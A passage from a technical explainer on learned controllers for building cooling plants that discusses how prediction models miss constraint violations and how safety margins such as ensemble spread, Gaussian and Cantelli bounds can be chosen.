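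The team then turned each such relationship into a *unit test*, a software term for a small check of one behaviour. Each test takes a recorded moment, changes one command, keeps every other input fixed and compares the change in the prediction with the expected change. One test started from a chiller setpoint of 42°F and checked how predicted energy use changed when the setpoint moved up or down by half a degree. Another changed the number of chillers from two to one. In early versions of the model, the number of chillers had no effect on the prediction.

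The team eventually had a few dozen relationships and too many individual tests to inspect by hand. It combined them into one score:

$$\text{score} = \underset{r}{\text{average}}\;\; \underset{d}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{|p_{d,r} - e_{d,r}|}{n_r}$$

Here $p_{d,r}$ is the predicted change for relationship $r$ at recorded moment $d$, $e_{d,r}$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts different relationships on the same scale. A lower score is better. This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

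The score depends on the quality of the expectations. The team could confirm the effect of running a second chiller because the records included periods with one chiller and with two. For a command that never varied in the records, the team had to use engineering knowledge to set the expected change. The tests also don't cover relationships that nobody thought of.

A simpler test checks only the direction of the response. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) describes one for models that predict room temperature. It replaces the recorded cooling with maximum cooling or none and looks for predictions that move the wrong way. With the cooling off, the room should never be colder than in the original prediction, so the test adds up any shortfall:

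$$\sum_t \min\big(T^{\text{off}}_t - T^{\text{original}}_t,\; 0\big)$$

If the differences at three steps are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7 degrees, the result is −0.2. But a network that ignores the cooling completely gets a perfect score, because every difference is zero. The test would therefore have missed BCOOLER's problem, which only a test of the size of the response could detect.

### What the BCOOLER team changed

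The team's first remedy was to give the networks fewer inputs. For each prediction, it started with the few commands that directly affect the result, then added a handful of measurements that were useful for prediction and were not, as far as the engineers knew, important *confounders*. A confounder influences both the command and the outcome, as the outdoor temperature does in the example above.

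In that example, a network that cannot see the outdoor temperature has to use the setpoint. The formula that fits the records is then

$$y = 10 + 0.75\,a$$

The model predicts 49°F for a setpoint of 52°F, so the controller correctly rejects the action. The prediction is still two degrees too low because the model now also uses the setpoint as a proxy for the weather. In a real plant, leaving out a measurement also discards information. Luo and colleagues report that the average squared error sometimes rose as the unit-test results improved, and that they accepted this to get a model that responded correctly to the commands.

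Different predictions needed different inputs. Water flow may depend only on the flow setpoint and a few measurements near the pump, while energy use depends on almost every command. The team therefore grouped predictions that could share inputs and gave each group its own branch of the network, called a *tower*. On the unit tests, this design's predictions matched the expected responses much better than those of a single network that used the same inputs for every prediction.

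The model still got some responses wrong, including how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, which mattered because those pumps use a lot of power. The team then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although it had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues suspect that the old controller's commands were so strongly correlated with conditions that the network could not separate the effects of the two.

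This remedy can be used only after the learned controller has started running the plant, when its model is weakest. Varied data also accumulate slowly. BCOOLER explores on about 5% of its steps, or roughly 15 times in a full day of control, although its other actions also vary more than the old controller's.

It is unclear how much each change helped, because the trials were too short to compare two versions of the controller under similar weather and loads. The model's responses improved in the unit tests, but the team could not measure how many violations this prevented.

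### Building physics into the model

Another remedy is to design the model so that it cannot respond in the wrong direction. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) does this for three rooms in a Swiss apartment, using three years of data. Even a simple linear model came out with physically impossible coefficients when the researchers fitted it in the usual way. For a single heated room, their solution is roughly

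$$T_{k+1} = T_k + f(x_k) + a\,u_k - b\,(T_k - T^{\text{out}}_k)$$

where $T_k$ is the room temperature at step $k$, $u_k$ is the heating power and $T^{\text{out}}_k$ is the outdoor temperature. The neural network $f$ handles complicated influences such as sunshine and the time of day. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are exponentials of learned numbers, so they are always positive, and the researchers prove that more heating always raises the predicted temperature as long as the coefficients stay small. The proof also requires that $f$ never receives the heating power or the room and outdoor temperatures as inputs, since it could otherwise cancel the physical terms. Zhan and colleagues also used a physics-informed model, in a data-centre controller that they went on to test on live equipment.

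A positive coefficient can still be far too small. The model in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) has the same weakness. It predicts the power used for cooling and other support equipment at the Frontier supercomputer. Its constraints ensure that the predicted power never falls when coolant flow or heat increases, but a prediction that doesn't change also satisfies them. The model's average error was 0.026 megawatts, against typical values of 0.5 to 1.1. However, Jadhav and Liu divided a year of ten-minute records at random into training and test sets, so most test records had close neighbours in the training data. The low error is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for commands that the operators never tried.

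Physical rules can also make a model worse. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much individual rules contributed to a model of a student office. Unsuitable rules reduced both its accuracy and physical consistency, although strict constraints on the model enforced the correct response.

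### Safe exploration on a running plant

The most direct way to learn what a command does is to vary it deliberately. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, did this on a Google server floor, where dozens of air handlers blow cooled air towards the servers. Each has a fan speed and a water valve to control. Every 30 seconds, the program changed each control by a random amount:

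$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\; \min(u_{\max},\; u_t + v_t)\big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the current value, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the limits of a range that past records suggested was safe, and $v_t$ is a random number between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Limiting the size of each change protects the equipment from wear. Because the changes are random, they don't follow the weather or the server load, so a model can separate their effects from those of the weather and load.

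Lazic and colleagues trained the same type of linear model on each of three data sets and let each version control the floor for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use in arbitrary units, and cover only times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
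| 3 hours of a learned controller always choosing what looked best | 140.4 |

The existing controllers had produced 56 times as much data, but they kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water. Lazic and colleagues suggest the model may have learned that offset instead of the effect of the fans and valves. The version trained on random exploration was the cheapest in all four combinations of high and low water temperature and server load, but its advantage over the second version was modest, and each was tested for only about a day.

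The third result suggests that data from a learned controller are not automatically useful. This controller's commands covered a wider range than the existing controllers' commands, but it never explored, and the model trained on its data led to the highest costs. BCOOLER's own data included deliberate exploration.

Random exploration within a fixed range satisfies the action constraints, but the readings are only likely to stay within their limits. A narrower range is safer, but the model learns less about commands outside it. The speed of the method also depends on the plant. Three hours at 30-second intervals is 360 steps, and BCOOLER would need 30 hours to take as many. The server floor also had dozens of similar units, so Lazic and colleagues could pool what they learned from all of them. A plant with three chillers has far fewer similar units to learn from.

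### Simulators and digital twins

A controller can try any command in a simulator without endangering equipment. In a 2024 post on its engineering blog, Meta said it used a simulator to train an airflow controller for its data centres because it considered learning on the live system too risky. The simulator is based on the physics of the building and its equipment. The training process starts from conditions in the historical records, tests various airflow setpoints in the simulator and uses the best ones to improve the policy. The simulator can also create conditions missing from the records and model a new data centre that has no records yet.

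In a pilot that began in 2021, the controller reduced the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. These results are better evidence than simulated ones, but the policy controlled only one setpoint, whereas BCOOLER controls 12. A policy could exploit any mistake in the simulator, and Meta's post gives no figures for the simulator's accuracy.

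A *digital twin* is a simulator of a particular plant that engineers keep up to date with new measurements. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, built one for a working data centre and calibrated it with historical data. Its average errors ranged from 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.89% for pump power. The researchers trained policies in the twin. In tests run there rather than on the live plant, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than a rule-based controller and kept within every temperature and humidity limit.

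The calibration errors are weaker evidence than they appear. They measure how well the twin reproduces historical operation, and the researchers note that records from rule-based control have little variety. The best policy consistently chose colder chilled water than the rule-based controller, so its predicted savings depend on how well the twin handles a change in operation. The physics in the twin should make it more reliable there than a network trained on the same records, but the calibration figures don't test this. They also exclude the air temperature and humidity at the server inlets, which the limits apply to.

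## Why a well-trained model still misses violations

A model can respond correctly to every command and still miss violations. Some effects appear after the period it predicts, and the plant changes after training. Weather and load are partly unpredictable, and a well-run plant produces few violations to learn from. A controller that searches thousands of actions for a low-cost one also tends to pick actions whose danger the model has underestimated. These causes leave different traces in the plant's logs, so an engineer can often tell them apart.

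### Effects that arrive after the prediction ends

BCOOLER's predictions cover 15 minutes. That is long enough for a change in water flow but too short for switching off a chiller, because the limit on frequent switching can keep the chiller off for up to two hours.

Suppose two chillers are running, and each can remove 500 tons of heat. The building's load is 450 tons and rises by one ton a minute. Switching one chiller off saves energy, and the remaining chiller can carry the load for the next 50 minutes, so even a perfect 15-minute prediction shows no violation. After that, the load exceeds the remaining chiller's capacity, but the controller must wait another 70 minutes before restarting the one it switched off. The surplus heat from those 70 minutes is enough to warm 10,000 gallons of water by about 6°F.

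More training would not help here, because the 15-minute prediction was correct. The controller had moved the plant into a state that was within its limits but had no safe way forward. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state *irrecoverable*. If $U$ is the set of states that violate a limit, then $s_0$ is irrecoverable when

$$s_0 \notin U \quad \text{and, for every sequence } a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots, \quad s_t \in U \text{ for some } t$$

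Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop. A robot joint moving too fast to brake before its position limit is in the same situation. So is the cooling plant once the chiller stops, if no other command can make up for the lost capacity. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls such states "unrecoverable" and concludes that an action is acceptable only if at least one safe action will always remain available afterwards.

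Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, after the system enters an irrecoverable state. A controller with a perfect model can then avoid these states by looking at least $H^*$ steps ahead. In the chiller example, the shortage begins ten steps after the switch, but BCOOLER's networks predict only three steps ahead.

A longer horizon brings other errors. Many models predict one step at a time and feed each prediction into the next. If such a model predicts 0.1°F too little warming at every five-minute step, it is wrong by 0.3°F after 15 minutes and by 2.4°F after two hours. BCOOLER's networks avoid this buildup because they predict the worst reading of the whole period directly, but a two-hour version would have to account for two hours of weather and later commands. In simulated robot tasks, Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of five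 and ten steps and found that ten worked slightly better.

The test by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues with a forbidden disk shows that a short horizon can cause violations even when the model is exact. Although avoiding the disk had priority over staying in the lane, their planner entered the disk in 2 of 5 runs when it planned four steps ahead, and in none when it planned 6, 8 or 12 steps ahead. When it carried out eight actions before planning again, instead of four, it entered the disk in 4 of 5 runs. Five runs per setting is a small sample, but both results match the chiller problem, where the controller plans too few steps ahead and cannot revise its decision. The BCOOLER team dealt with that problem by using a separate rule to choose the number of chillers.

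Delay can also make predictions within the horizon wrong. Water takes time to travel through pipes, so a command may not affect a sensor until several minutes later, a lag engineers call *dead time*. As Alves Neto (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, what the plant does next then depends on a command sent several steps earlier, so the latest readings are not enough to predict it. Suppose the supply sensor reads 44°F at 10:00 on two different days, and the setpoint is 44°F both times. On one day, the controller had raised the setpoint to 47°F at 9:55 and lowered it again at 10:00, and the warmer water has not yet reached the sensor. A model that receives only the latest readings and command must make the same prediction for both days.

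The usual remedy is to add recent readings and commands to the model's inputs. According to Alves Neto, this makes ordinary learning methods usable again, but they need more data because there are more inputs. That is a drawback for a plant that produces about 10,000 overlapping examples a month. Including the last three actions would add 36 inputs to BCOOLER's 62.

An engineer can recognise both problems by reviewing what happened before a violation. If the predictions were accurate at every step but the controller ran out of acceptable actions before the reading crossed the limit, the horizon was too short. The action that caused the violation may have been taken an hour or more earlier. Dead time causes prediction errors that occur mostly in the minutes after a command changes and disappear when the commands stay constant.

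### A plant that changes after training

A model learns how the plant behaved while engineers were collecting the data. Luo and colleagues describe several ways their plants' behavior later departed from that data. Mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers and reduce its capacity. Cleaning off this fouling restores the efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift out of calibration until a technician resets them. During the trial, engineers also made several changes to the software that turns BCOOLER's recommendations into equipment commands.

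These changes push the predictions in different directions:

| Change | Pace | Likely error in a model trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Months to years | Predicts more cooling than the chiller can deliver, so misses violations |
| Cleaning | Immediate | Predicts less cooling than the chiller can deliver, so rejects safe actions |
| Sensor drift | Gradual | Predictions and readings move slowly apart |
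| Sensor recalibration | Immediate | Predictions are wrong by a constant amount |
| New control software | Immediate | The same command has a different effect |

An efficient control rule can become dangerous when a sensor is recalibrated. BCOOLER learned that a chiller's sensor and the main supply sensor differed by 2°F, so it set the chiller to 47°F to bring the main sensor to its 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues do not report what recalibration would do, but their numbers suggest that if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a 47°F setpoint would produce 47°F water. The model would still predict 45°F, so the controller would apply a rule that had worked for months and exceed the limit by 2°F.

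The result is the same if the main sensor was the faulty one. After the technician corrects it, a setpoint of 47°F gives a main reading of 47°F. In this case, however, the water was two degrees too warm before the correction, and the records showed no violation because the faulty sensor defined the limit.

Daily retraining corrects such an error only slowly if the old records stay in the training data. For example, a simple model that learns one average offset would learn 1.5°F after 30 days with an offset of 2°F and ten days with none. The controller would then choose a setpoint of 46.5°F, and the temperature would still exceed the limit by 1.5°F. A network that receives both sensors' readings might adapt faster, but only if it learned from its training data to use the difference between them. The ensemble spread gives little warning, since all ten networks learned the same offset from the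 same records.

Luo and colleagues detected the drift by comparing a chiller's outlet sensor with the main sensor when only that chiller was running, because the two then measure nearly the same water. They plotted the two readings against each other and checked whether the points lay on the line where they are equal. The plot showed both the drift and a large jump when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. Small differences can remain after a good calibration because the sensors are in slightly different places.

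For other changes, the engineer can plot the prediction error over time. A steady slope suggests fouling or drift, and a sudden step suggests maintenance or new software, which the maintenance log can confirm. *Adapting to Change*, a 2025 comparison of building temperature models, found such steps after a retrofit and after a change in occupancy. The errors settled once the training data included the new conditions, but stayed high for a long time in a model that was never updated. Mixing old and new data increased the error of models trained from scratch, which is the same problem as the averaged offset.

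A controller's overall behaviour can reveal a change as well. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) tracks the averages and variances of four quantities and measures how far they are from their values during 35 days of acceptable operation. In one test, starting on the third day, the equipment received a temperature setpoint 1°C lower than the controller had requested, and the distance then exceeded its alarm threshold. This kind of alarm detects that something has changed, but an engineer still has to find the cause.

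It is less clear how much sensor drift matters in practice. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a climate-control platform for indoor farming with thousands of sensors in more than 30 facilities. Its developers found that control got worse mainly because of sensor drift, not the control algorithm. They observed this at real sites but did not test it in a controlled comparison.

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) found much smaller effects of drift in a simulation of 20 building zones. A simple controller increased the ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. Compared with an identical controller that received the true concentration, it made a different decision 2.59% of the time with ordinary drift and 7% of the time with eight times as much drift. The share of time above 1,000 parts per million hardly changed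 in either case.

There are good reasons not to apply that result to BCOOLER. The simulated drift was random, so some sensors read too high and others too low. With ordinary drift, unnecessary and missed interventions were almost equally common, at 1.31% and 1.29% of decisions. BCOOLER's offset was constant and always pushed the plant in the same direction. The simulated zones also exceeded the threshold about 41% of the time even with perfect sensors, so a few wrong decisions could not change the total much. When a plant runs exactly at its limit, even a small error in the wrong direction can push it over. Saad Saoud also notes that a small measurement error near a control threshold can have disproportionate consequences.

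### Unpredictable loads and rare violations

Even if a plant never changed, the same readings and commands would not always lead to the same result. The inputs at 10:00 may not show that the clouds will clear at 10:05 or that a crowd is about to enter a shopping centre. Suppose the best possible prediction of the peak temperature is 44.6°F, and unpredictable changes in load scatter the actual peaks around this value with a standard deviation of 0.4°F. If the scatter is normally distributed, about 16% of the peaks exceed the 45°F limit. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict 44.6°F, and more data of the same kind only bring its prediction closer to that average.

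Luo and colleagues faced more of this variation than Google had in its data centres, where cooling demand is relatively stable. One sign of it is a prediction error that does not shrink as more data are collected. If the errors cluster around events such as shops opening or a storm arriving, adding an input such as a calendar or a weather forecast may help. If they are scattered evenly, probably nothing in the available data predicts them.

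Violations are also rare, so a good average score can hide failure on the few examples that matter. Suppose a month's 10,000 examples include 50 violations. A model that always predicts "safe" is right 99.5% of the time but never detects a violation. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026), which trains models to give safety warnings for drones and other machines, describes this as a key difficulty.

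Predicting a temperature instead of a yes or no reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose that the model's typical error is 0.3°F on the safe examples and that it predicts every one of the 50 violations 2°F too low. Its root-mean-square error over the whole month is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9{,}950 \times 0.3^2 + 50 \times 2^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.33$$

An engineer who looks only at this figure would see it rise from 0.30 to 0.33, even though the model missed almost every violation. Because neighbouring examples overlap, the 50 examples may also come from only ten separate events, perhaps all on the same two hot afternoons. Engineers can detect the missed violations by measuring the error separately for readings near or beyond the limit and counting how many actual violations the model predicted.

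Interventions make dangerous situations look safer in the training data than they are. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that people stop whenever it nears an obstacle. The last recorded state contains no collision, so methods that learn from such records often treat it as safe, even though the robot would have hit the obstacle if nobody had stopped it.

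If an operator at a cooling plant starts another chiller whenever the water reaches 44.8°F, each high temperature in the records is soon followed by a lower one. A model trained on those records without the operator's action as an input can learn that 44.8°F is harmless. An engineer should check what ended each near-violation in the data, and treat a rescue by an operator or the old controller as a warning rather than an example of safe operation.

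Xue and colleagues try to generate the missing examples. A language model turns a written description of the safety limit into a deliberately strict test for unsafe states. A second model, trained on the safe records, simulates what could happen next to generate violations for training. Adding these examples reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. But the simulated violations come from a model trained on few or no real ones, so the method is most reliable when a violation is only a few steps away from the recorded data.

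A controller that gets safer also produces fewer violations for its model to learn from. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), training data that drift towards safe examples can make a predictor forget how to recognise failures. Its method stores unsafe examples separately and continues to include a chosen proportion of them in training. In a cooling plant, this conflicts with the need to forget outdated records. A violation recorded before the chiller was cleaned or the sensor corrected may teach the model something that is no longer true, yet it may be one of the few examples available.

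### Searching through the model's mistakes

A model with no average error can still be too optimistic about the actions a controller chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in the analysis of business and policy decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to choose one they have overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, although none of the estimates is biased.

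In a controller with limits, the search favours actions whose danger the model underestimates. Suppose that the limit is 45°F and that an action would really lead to a peak of 45.5°F. The model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4°F. The controller keeps a margin of 0.2°F, so it accepts any action with a predicted peak of 44.8°F or less. To accept this one, it needs a prediction that is at least 0.7°F too low. The probability of that is

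$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{44.8-45.5}{0.4}\right) = \Phi(-1.75) \approx 0.04$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An error rate of 4% may seem acceptable, but the controller does not check just one action. If it checks $n$ such actions and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1-(1-0.04)^n$:

| Unsafe actions checked | Probability that at least one passes |
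|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 98% |

Among 100 such actions, the lowest predicted peak would be about 44.5°F on average, a full degree below the truth.

An unsafe action causes harm only if the controller also prefers it to the safe ones. This often happens in a cooling plant because warmer chilled water takes less energy to produce. An action that wrongly passes the temperature check may well appear to use less energy than any action that correctly passes.

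The assumption of independent errors makes the danger look greater than it is. BCOOLER uses the same networks to score up to 100,000 candidates, and two setpoints half a degree apart will usually have similar errors. It also draws most of its candidates close to the previous command. If 100 unsafe actions fell into ten groups and all the errors within a group were identical, the effective number would be ten and the probability 34%. If all 100 shared a single error, the probability would be 4%. Nobody has measured the effective number for BCOOLER, but it is certainly far below 100,000. However, when errors are shared, a prediction that is too low for one action is also too low for all the similar ones, so the search cannot detect the error by comparing them.

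Researchers have measured this kind of bias in reinforcement learning algorithms. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain it with the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Here $Q_C(s,a)$ is the true future cost of an action, such as the expected number of violations, and $\epsilon_a$ is an estimation error that averages zero. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate tends to select one with a negative error. The researchers compared the cost estimates of two established algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 simulated runs. The estimates were consistently and substantially too low during training. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had also reported underestimated costs together with broken limits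 in another common algorithm.

In those algorithms, the bias can grow because temporal-difference learning uses the low estimates as targets for further training. BCOOLER avoids that feedback by computing its labels from recorded readings. But it still chooses each action by comparing noisy predictions, so the bias in the choice remains.

Choosing among whole policies has the same effect. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers estimating the risk of several policies and deploying the most aggressive one that still looks safe. That choice favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. An engineer who trains 20 versions of a controller and deploys the one with the best simulated savings and no predicted violations is making this choice, even if each version searches only a few actions.

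New data correct some of these mistakes. After BCOOLER takes an action whose peak the model underestimated, the actual reading enters the training data, and the next day's model should predict that action better. The search can then choose another action whose peak is still underestimated. Overestimates last longer, because the controller rejects those actions and never collects the readings that would correct them.

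An engineer can detect a selection problem by computing the average of actual peak minus predicted peak twice, once over a set of test records and once over the actions the controller chose. If the average is close to zero for the test records but, say, 0.3°F for the chosen actions, the model predicts peaks that are too low where the controller uses it. A fouled chiller or a faulty sensor would usually shift both averages, as long as the test records are recent.

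### When errors cause caution and when they cause violations

Only some model errors make a controller dangerous. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested this by giving their planner different kinds of faulty information. They reused the earlier task with the forbidden disk, but replaced the lane with a square workspace, and ran each version with five random seeds. In the table, a negative distance means the point crossed the boundary.

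| Information given to the planner | Smallest distance to the goal | Smallest distance to the disk | Smallest distance to the workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances and exact motion | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Distances from a neural network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Distances from a network trained on only half of the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Distances with random errors (standard deviation 0.35) | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
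| Exact distances, but an 80% error in the speed of motion | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

A well-trained network worked as well as exact distances. The two less accurate estimates of distance made the planner so cautious that it stopped well short of the goal. With the wrong speed, the planner reached the goal but broke limits in 3 of the 5 runs. It planned a path around the disk, but the point actually cut across the edge.

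The planner was probably cautious under random errors because it judged each plan by its worst step. If a plan has eight steps at the same true distance from the disk, and each estimate has its own random error, the smallest estimate will be about 0.5 too low on average. This makes safe plans look unsafe, and here it apparently outweighed the optimiser's curse, even though the planner searched 1,200 plans in each round. A single prediction for the whole period, like BCOOLER's, lacks this bias towards caution. The network trained on half of the workspace wrongly predicted danger in the other half, but another network could just as easily have predicted safety there.

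In a harder test by the same researchers, a simulated robot had to push a block while avoiding a disk and staying in a lane. The researchers first gave the planner exact information, then replaced it with predictions that neural networks made from images. When avoiding the disk had priority, this change raised the share of steps inside the disk from 0.5% to 10.4%. When staying in the lane had priority, the share of steps outside the lane fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. The results varied widely between runs. The learned predictions left the block further from its goal in both cases but did not consistently increase violations.

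These are small simulated experiments, and the speed test used only one size of error. Still, a cooling plant's controller resembles the planner that had the wrong speed more than it resembles the cautious ones. The facility manager has specified an exact limit of 45°F, so the uncertainty is in how the plant will behave. Fouling, dead time or a recalibrated sensor can make the water warmer than the model predicts. The log would then show predictions comfortably within the limit right up to the violation.

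## Choosing a safety margin

A controller can allow for predictions that are too low by leaving a margin below the limit. If its predictions are sometimes a degree too low, it can keep the water below 45°F most of the time by accepting only actions with a predicted peak of 44°F or less. This wastes energy whenever the prediction was right, because the water is then colder than necessary. The margin should therefore depend on the size of the errors. BCOOLER sets its margin from the ensemble spread, which is easy to compute but measures only some of the error.

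### BCOOLER's rule

For each candidate action, BCOOLER's ten networks make ten predictions of the worst reading. Luo and colleagues keep the action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is the spread, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a multiplier, which the team set to 1. For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the controller subtracts the margin instead.

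Suppose the limit is 45°F, the mean prediction is 44.2°F and the spread is 0.3°F:

| α | Mean plus margin (°F) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5 | Keep |
| 2 | 44.8 | Keep |
| 3 | 45.1 | Discard |

The margin widens when the networks' predictions differ more, as they tend to for commands that are rare in the training data. An action with the same mean but a spread of 1°F would fail even at $\alpha=1$.

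BCOOLER uses the same $\alpha$ for all 24 observation constraints and for energy. When it is not exploring, it picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use plus $\alpha$ times the spread of that prediction. Raising $\alpha$ to prevent violations therefore also makes the controller less likely to try unfamiliar ways of saving energy. A plant would need separate multipliers to treat a limit that protects equipment differently from one that protects comfort.

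Even if the spread captured every source of error, $\alpha=1$ would be a small margin. With normally distributed errors, an action that barely passes would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. Such actions are common in a cooling plant because they save energy.

### What the spread leaves out

The spread measures *model uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data about an action. It does not measure *plant noise*, the variation in readings that the inputs cannot predict, such as the effect of a passing cloud. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes ensembles that estimate both. Each network predicts a variance as well as a mean, and the total is

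$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the predicted variances} + \text{variance of the predicted means}$$

The first term is the plant noise and the second is the square of the spread. BCOOLER's networks predict only a mean, so its rule contains only the second term.

In the example above, suppose that plant noise has a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The predicted peak is 0.8°F below the limit. Judged by the spread alone, that is 2.7 standard deviations, and the chance of a violation is about 0.4%. The true standard deviation is

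$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.6^2}\approx 0.67$$

so the limit is only 1.2 standard deviations away and the chance is about 12%.

More training data can make this worse. If the spread of the networks' predictions falls to 0.1°F while the noise stays the same, the rule accepts a predicted peak of 44.9°F, which has a 43% chance of breaking the limit. The networks all predict the average accurately, but real readings often exceed it.

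The same problem affects anything else the inputs don't show. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies ensembles that predict the movement of a simulated block. If the networks receive only the starting image and the planned actions, a later shove to the block cannot affect their predictions, so their disagreement stays the same. Likewise, BCOOLER's spread at 10:00 cannot reflect a crowd that arrives at 10:05.

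The spread can also be a poor measure of model uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear model with more inputs than examples, where the spread is proportional to the size of the random starting weights. Doubling those weights doubles the spread, even though the data are the same. Practical ensembles fall between this case and one in which training makes the networks' predictions too similar. A multiplier of 1 can therefore give different degrees of protection for two network designs.

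*UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from logged data, treats the spread as a reliable sign that a situation is unfamiliar, but notes that the spread's scale depends on the task. An engineer can reconcile these views by using the spread to rank actions and measured errors to set the multiplier. The engineer can compare predictions with later readings and calculate the variance of the errors. If that variance is 0.45 and the average squared spread is 0.09, the remaining 0.36 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.6°F.

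### Many limits and many steps

A margin that looks safe for one limit may be too small for a whole plant. If each of 24 limits has a 1% chance of a violation and the limits are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 21\%$$

at every step. Time has the same effect. A single limit with a 1% risk in each 15-minute period would have a violation on about 62% of days if the periods were independent.

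Real limits are related to one another, and many readings are far from their bounds, so the true figures are probably lower. *Boole's inequality* allows safe planning without knowing these relationships, because the chance that at least one event happens is no more than the sum of the individual chances. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) uses it to divide an acceptable total risk equally among the limits. Keeping the total to 1% per step would allow each of BCOOLER's 24 limits a risk of about 0.04%.

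### Fixed, Gaussian and Cantelli margins

The simplest margin is a fixed offset, such as always staying 1°F below the limit. Operators can understand it easily, and it doesn't shrink when the networks agree. It assumes that errors larger than the offset are rare in all conditions, so it may be larger than needed on a calm night and too small on a stormy afternoon.

A *Gaussian* margin assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation. For a 5% risk, it is 1.64 standard deviations, or 1.1°F in the example, so the controller would accept predictions up to 43.9°F. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, this margin is too small, especially when the allowed risk is very low.

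*Cantelli's inequality* removes the assumption about the shape of the distribution. For any quantity $Z$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and any positive $d$,

$$P(Z-m\ge d)\le \frac{s^2}{s^2+d^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk $\varepsilon$ gives the margin

$$d = s\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

At 5% risk this is 4.36 standard deviations, or 2.9°F in the example. The gap between the two margins grows quickly as the acceptable risk falls:

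| Acceptable risk | Gaussian margin (standard deviations) | Cantelli margin (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 2% | 2.05 | 7.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 1% shared among 24 limits | 3.34 | 49.0 |

No smaller margin is valid for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. In the worst case at 5% risk, the reading is 0.23 standard deviations below its mean 95% of the time and 4.36 standard deviations above it the remaining 5%. A plant could behave somewhat like this if a machine occasionally trips, but most errors are less extreme.

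Mowbray and colleagues used the Cantelli margin for a simulated batch bioprocess. Because this margin is known to make controllers too cautious, they multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 for each limit and searched for the best factors in simulation. With a factor below 1, the general guarantee no longer holds, and the margin is only as reliable as the simulation. They also subtracted a penalty for model uncertainty from the reward, so that the policy would rely less on conditions where that uncertainty was high.

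### What a distribution-free margin costs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the inequality during training. Their method, Canary, adds up the cost $C$ of each simulated run and requires the probability that $C$ exceeds a limit $\ell$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. It enforces this through

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\operatorname{Var}(C)\le(\ell-\mathbb{E}[C])^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le\ell$$

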